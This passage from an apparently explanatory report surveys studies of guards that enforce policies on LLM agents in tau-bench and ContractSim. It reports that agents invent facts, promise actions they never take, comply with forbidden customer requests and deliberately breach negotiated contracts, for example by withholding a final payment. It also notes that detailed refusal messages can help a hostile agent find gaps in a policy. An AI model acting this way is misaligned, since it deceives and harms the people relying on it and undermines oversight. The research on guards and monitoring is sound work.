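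The models also failed in different ways, which matters for a contract that covers several models. On airline tasks, 78 per cent of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations were misstatements or breaches of the airline's policy. Mistral-Large-3 more often got facts wrong, for example by inventing flight details or miscalculating refunds. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, received the customer's consent and then never carried it out. As in ContrAgent's tests, a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss many of these failures.

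Cao and colleagues found faults in the benchmark itself. In some tasks, the reference answer left out legitimate alternatives, so an agent could fail by doing something acceptable. In others, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

### When enforcement costs little

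Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, found that enforcement on τ-bench usually raised safe success. Before each tool call runs, their system, Agent-C, uses a solver to check whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with that call added. The solver can query the database, for instance to see who owns an order. If the call fails the check, the model has to produce another. With open models, Agent-C can regenerate only the faulty part, such as one argument.

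The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B with four levels of protection.

| Guard | Retail, runs without a breach | Retail, correct and safe | Airline, runs without a breach | Airline, correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard, a language model as judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec, programmed rules | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
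| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C guarantees compliance with the rules it encodes, so the scores of 100 per cent are expected. The gains in safe success are more informative, but they could come from agents completing more tasks overall or from completing the same number with fewer rule violations. AgentSpec's lead on airline tasks is only one or two tasks out of 50.

Stronger models gained less because they broke fewer rules to begin with. In retail, Agent-C raised safe success from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0 to 73.6 per cent for GPT-5. Agent-C made more difference when a simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of these retail runs, and with Agent-C it never complied. However, there were only 17 such tasks, and zero failures in 17 independent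 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent.

Palumbo and colleagues also found that FORGE did little to hinder agents in airline and retail tasks. In tasks where FORGE had blocked at least one action, the only ones it could have affected, agents did about as well with it as without it, and complied better. Average running time changed by less than 7 per cent and cost by less than 4 per cent. Agent-C caused a larger slowdown. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

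*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains how a block can even help an agent finish its task. A forbidden change can silently spoil the database so that the agent can no longer reach the correct final state. If a gate blocks the change, the agent can still complete the task. In the sale, blocking an early payment similarly leaves the assistant with money to pay after delivery.

Kamath and colleagues and Sah and colleagues both used τ-bench, so the tasks can't explain why their results differ so much. Small model size doesn't fully explain it either. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in the verifier-tax study, yet with Agent-C it reached a safe success rate of 42 per cent on retail tasks and 39 per cent on airline tasks. But it also did better than those models without any guard, at 11 and 12 per cent, so other differences must matter too. One team simulated the customer with Claude Sonnet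 4.5 and the other with a small Qwen model, and the teams defined violations differently.

The best clue is the result for DynaGuard, a small language model used as a judge, because it was tested with the same tasks, agent and written policy as Agent-C. With DynaGuard, the agent broke fewer rules than it did without a guard but completed far fewer retail tasks. ContrAgent's comparison with a second model acting as guard had a similar outcome. This suggests that much of the drop in completed tasks comes from unreliable judgments about single actions, although a stronger judge might do better.

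How safe success is defined affects the measured rate even when nothing is enforced. Without a guard, GPT-5's safe success rate in retail was 71 per cent in tests by Kamath and colleagues, who check tool calls, and 58 per cent in tests by Cao and colleagues, who also count false statements. The simulated customers differed too, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

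The agents in the verifier-tax study didn't always recover even though they received the verifier's objections, so feedback alone isn't enough to guarantee recovery. Other tests suggest that good feedback helps, particularly if the contract forbids too much. *Sapien* (2026) explains that an imperfect policy may block some legitimate ways to do a task while leaving others open, so Sapien's messages tell the agent which argument failed which condition and include the condition's source code. These details can help an honest assistant find a permitted route, but a hostile one can also use them to look for gaps in the policy.

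*MetaPermit* (2026) compared three responses to a forbidden call in 70 cases that involved attacks. Agents still completed the user's task in 32.5 per cent of cases when told only that the call had failed authorisation, and in 34.9 per cent when told nothing, so a bare refusal was no better than silence. They recovered more often when given a full explanation of the failed condition. After a bare refusal, 70 per cent of agents made at least one more forbidden call.

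On τ²-bench, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that explaining refusals increased the number of recoveries but didn't make agents that recovered more likely to solve the task. Those agents solved 72.9 per cent of tasks with an explanation and 76.5 per cent without one. Agents that didn't recover solved about 35 per cent either way.

One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with explanations. It solved 43 tasks only without explanations and 30 only with them. But in 35 of those 43 tasks, the agent in the run with explanations was never refused, so it saw no explanation that could have caused its failure. Each task ran only once in each condition, and the simulated customer didn't always say the same things.

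A gate can't make an agent act. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the failures that remained with the gate in place were omissions.

### ContractSim: agents that write their own contract

In the tests described so far, people wrote the policies and agents had to follow them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, with Max Kleiman-Weiner and Tan Zhi-Xuan, 2026) studies agents that negotiate a contract and then carry it out. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The two have up to 50 rounds to agree on prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, alternating between six payment weeks and five production weeks.

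The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes at prices that may change. In the most uncertain settings, between half and all of an order arrives, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil every production week. The customer sees only the finished dishes, and neither side can renegotiate.

To evaluate a contract, another language model translates it into prices, a delivery schedule, a payment schedule and any of four contingency clauses. Two of the clauses let the caterer substitute dishes of equal value or make up a shortfall later, one lets the customer deduct a shortfall from the next payment, and one ends the dealings after a breach. Together, the prices, schedules and clauses define a test C that assigns a complete trace τ 1 if it complies with the contract and 0 if it doesn't.

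A party's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has seen. Since ingredients can go missing by chance, the contract doesn't require every possible trace to pass. It permits a pair of policies π if

P(C(τ) = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − ε,

with ε set to 0.05. The clauses thus constrain the joint behaviour of the two parties. If the customer never pays and the caterer therefore can't buy ingredients, their pair of policies fails, even if the same caterer would comply with a customer who paid.

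The definition also gives each contract a value for each side, which is what that side can expect if each complies until the other breaks a term. The contract is mutually beneficial if both sides expect more than they would without a deal.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine combinations of customer and caterer, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, every combination produced mutually beneficial contracts on average. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine did. Seven did in the other, which had the same uncertainty but more gain to share because the customer valued the dishes more highly.

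The agents agreed on contingency clauses only when their instructions encouraged them to. If half the tomatoes fail to arrive, a missing soup is a breach under a contract without such clauses, although the customer might have accepted pasta instead. This is overconstraint. Sajja and Zimmermann calculate that contingencies could have given both sides more at the same reliability. Yet when they told the agents to include contingencies, the contracts became hardly more reliable; an exception helps only if it fits what is likely to go wrong.

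In the second stage, the models received 180 prepared contracts and faced an opponent that complied until the model broke a term. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the model and its role. As the caterer, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke it in 16.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 28.9 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 41.7 per cent. The highest rate, 90 per cent, was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived.

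Some breaches were due to bad luck, since even a program that always tried to comply broke 2.8 per cent of its contracts when acting as the caterer. But the models breached contracts that were easy to keep about as often as those that were hard. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches and 55.6 per cent of caterers' breaches as deliberate.

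The standard instructions told the agents simply to maximise their own utility, and the only consequence of breaking the contract was that the other side might stop cooperating. After the final delivery, the customer loses nothing if that happens. The loss s in the condition q·s > g is then zero, so the customer gains by withholding the last payment. A deposit as large as that payment would remove the incentive if its holder could confirm the deliveries.

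Sajja and Zimmermann instead told the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again. Breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. Among agents told both things, customers earned about as much as the complying program, but caterers earned substantially less. Much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking their contracts. The caterers' shortfall suggests that they planned production less well than the program did.

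### More parties, longer runs and newer models

In ContractSim, the two parties both see every payment and delivery, so each can tell when the other hasn't paid or delivered. If a carrier were added and the soup didn't arrive, the customer couldn't tell whether the caterer or the carrier was responsible, and stopping payment might punish the wrong one. The simulation also has no competing caterers, reputations or arbitrator. It pairs models from different companies, but they are all language models, unlike the three agents in the sale.

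The runs are also short. The verifier-tax study stopped conversations after 15 or 30 turns, and an 11-week catering contract gives the parties few chances to find a gap and return to it. In a longer relationship, an agent has more to lose from a breach but also more time to learn which breaches go unnoticed.

The three models in ContractSim date from 2026, but the studies of enforcement on τ-bench used small open models or leading models of 2025. A more capable agent may recover from a block more easily, but it may also find more of the unacceptable traces that a loose contract permits, so the older results don't show whether newer models would have a higher or lower safe success rate. The policies in these tests also resemble clauses 1 and 2 much more than clause 4, on reasonable quality, or clause 5, on equal prices.
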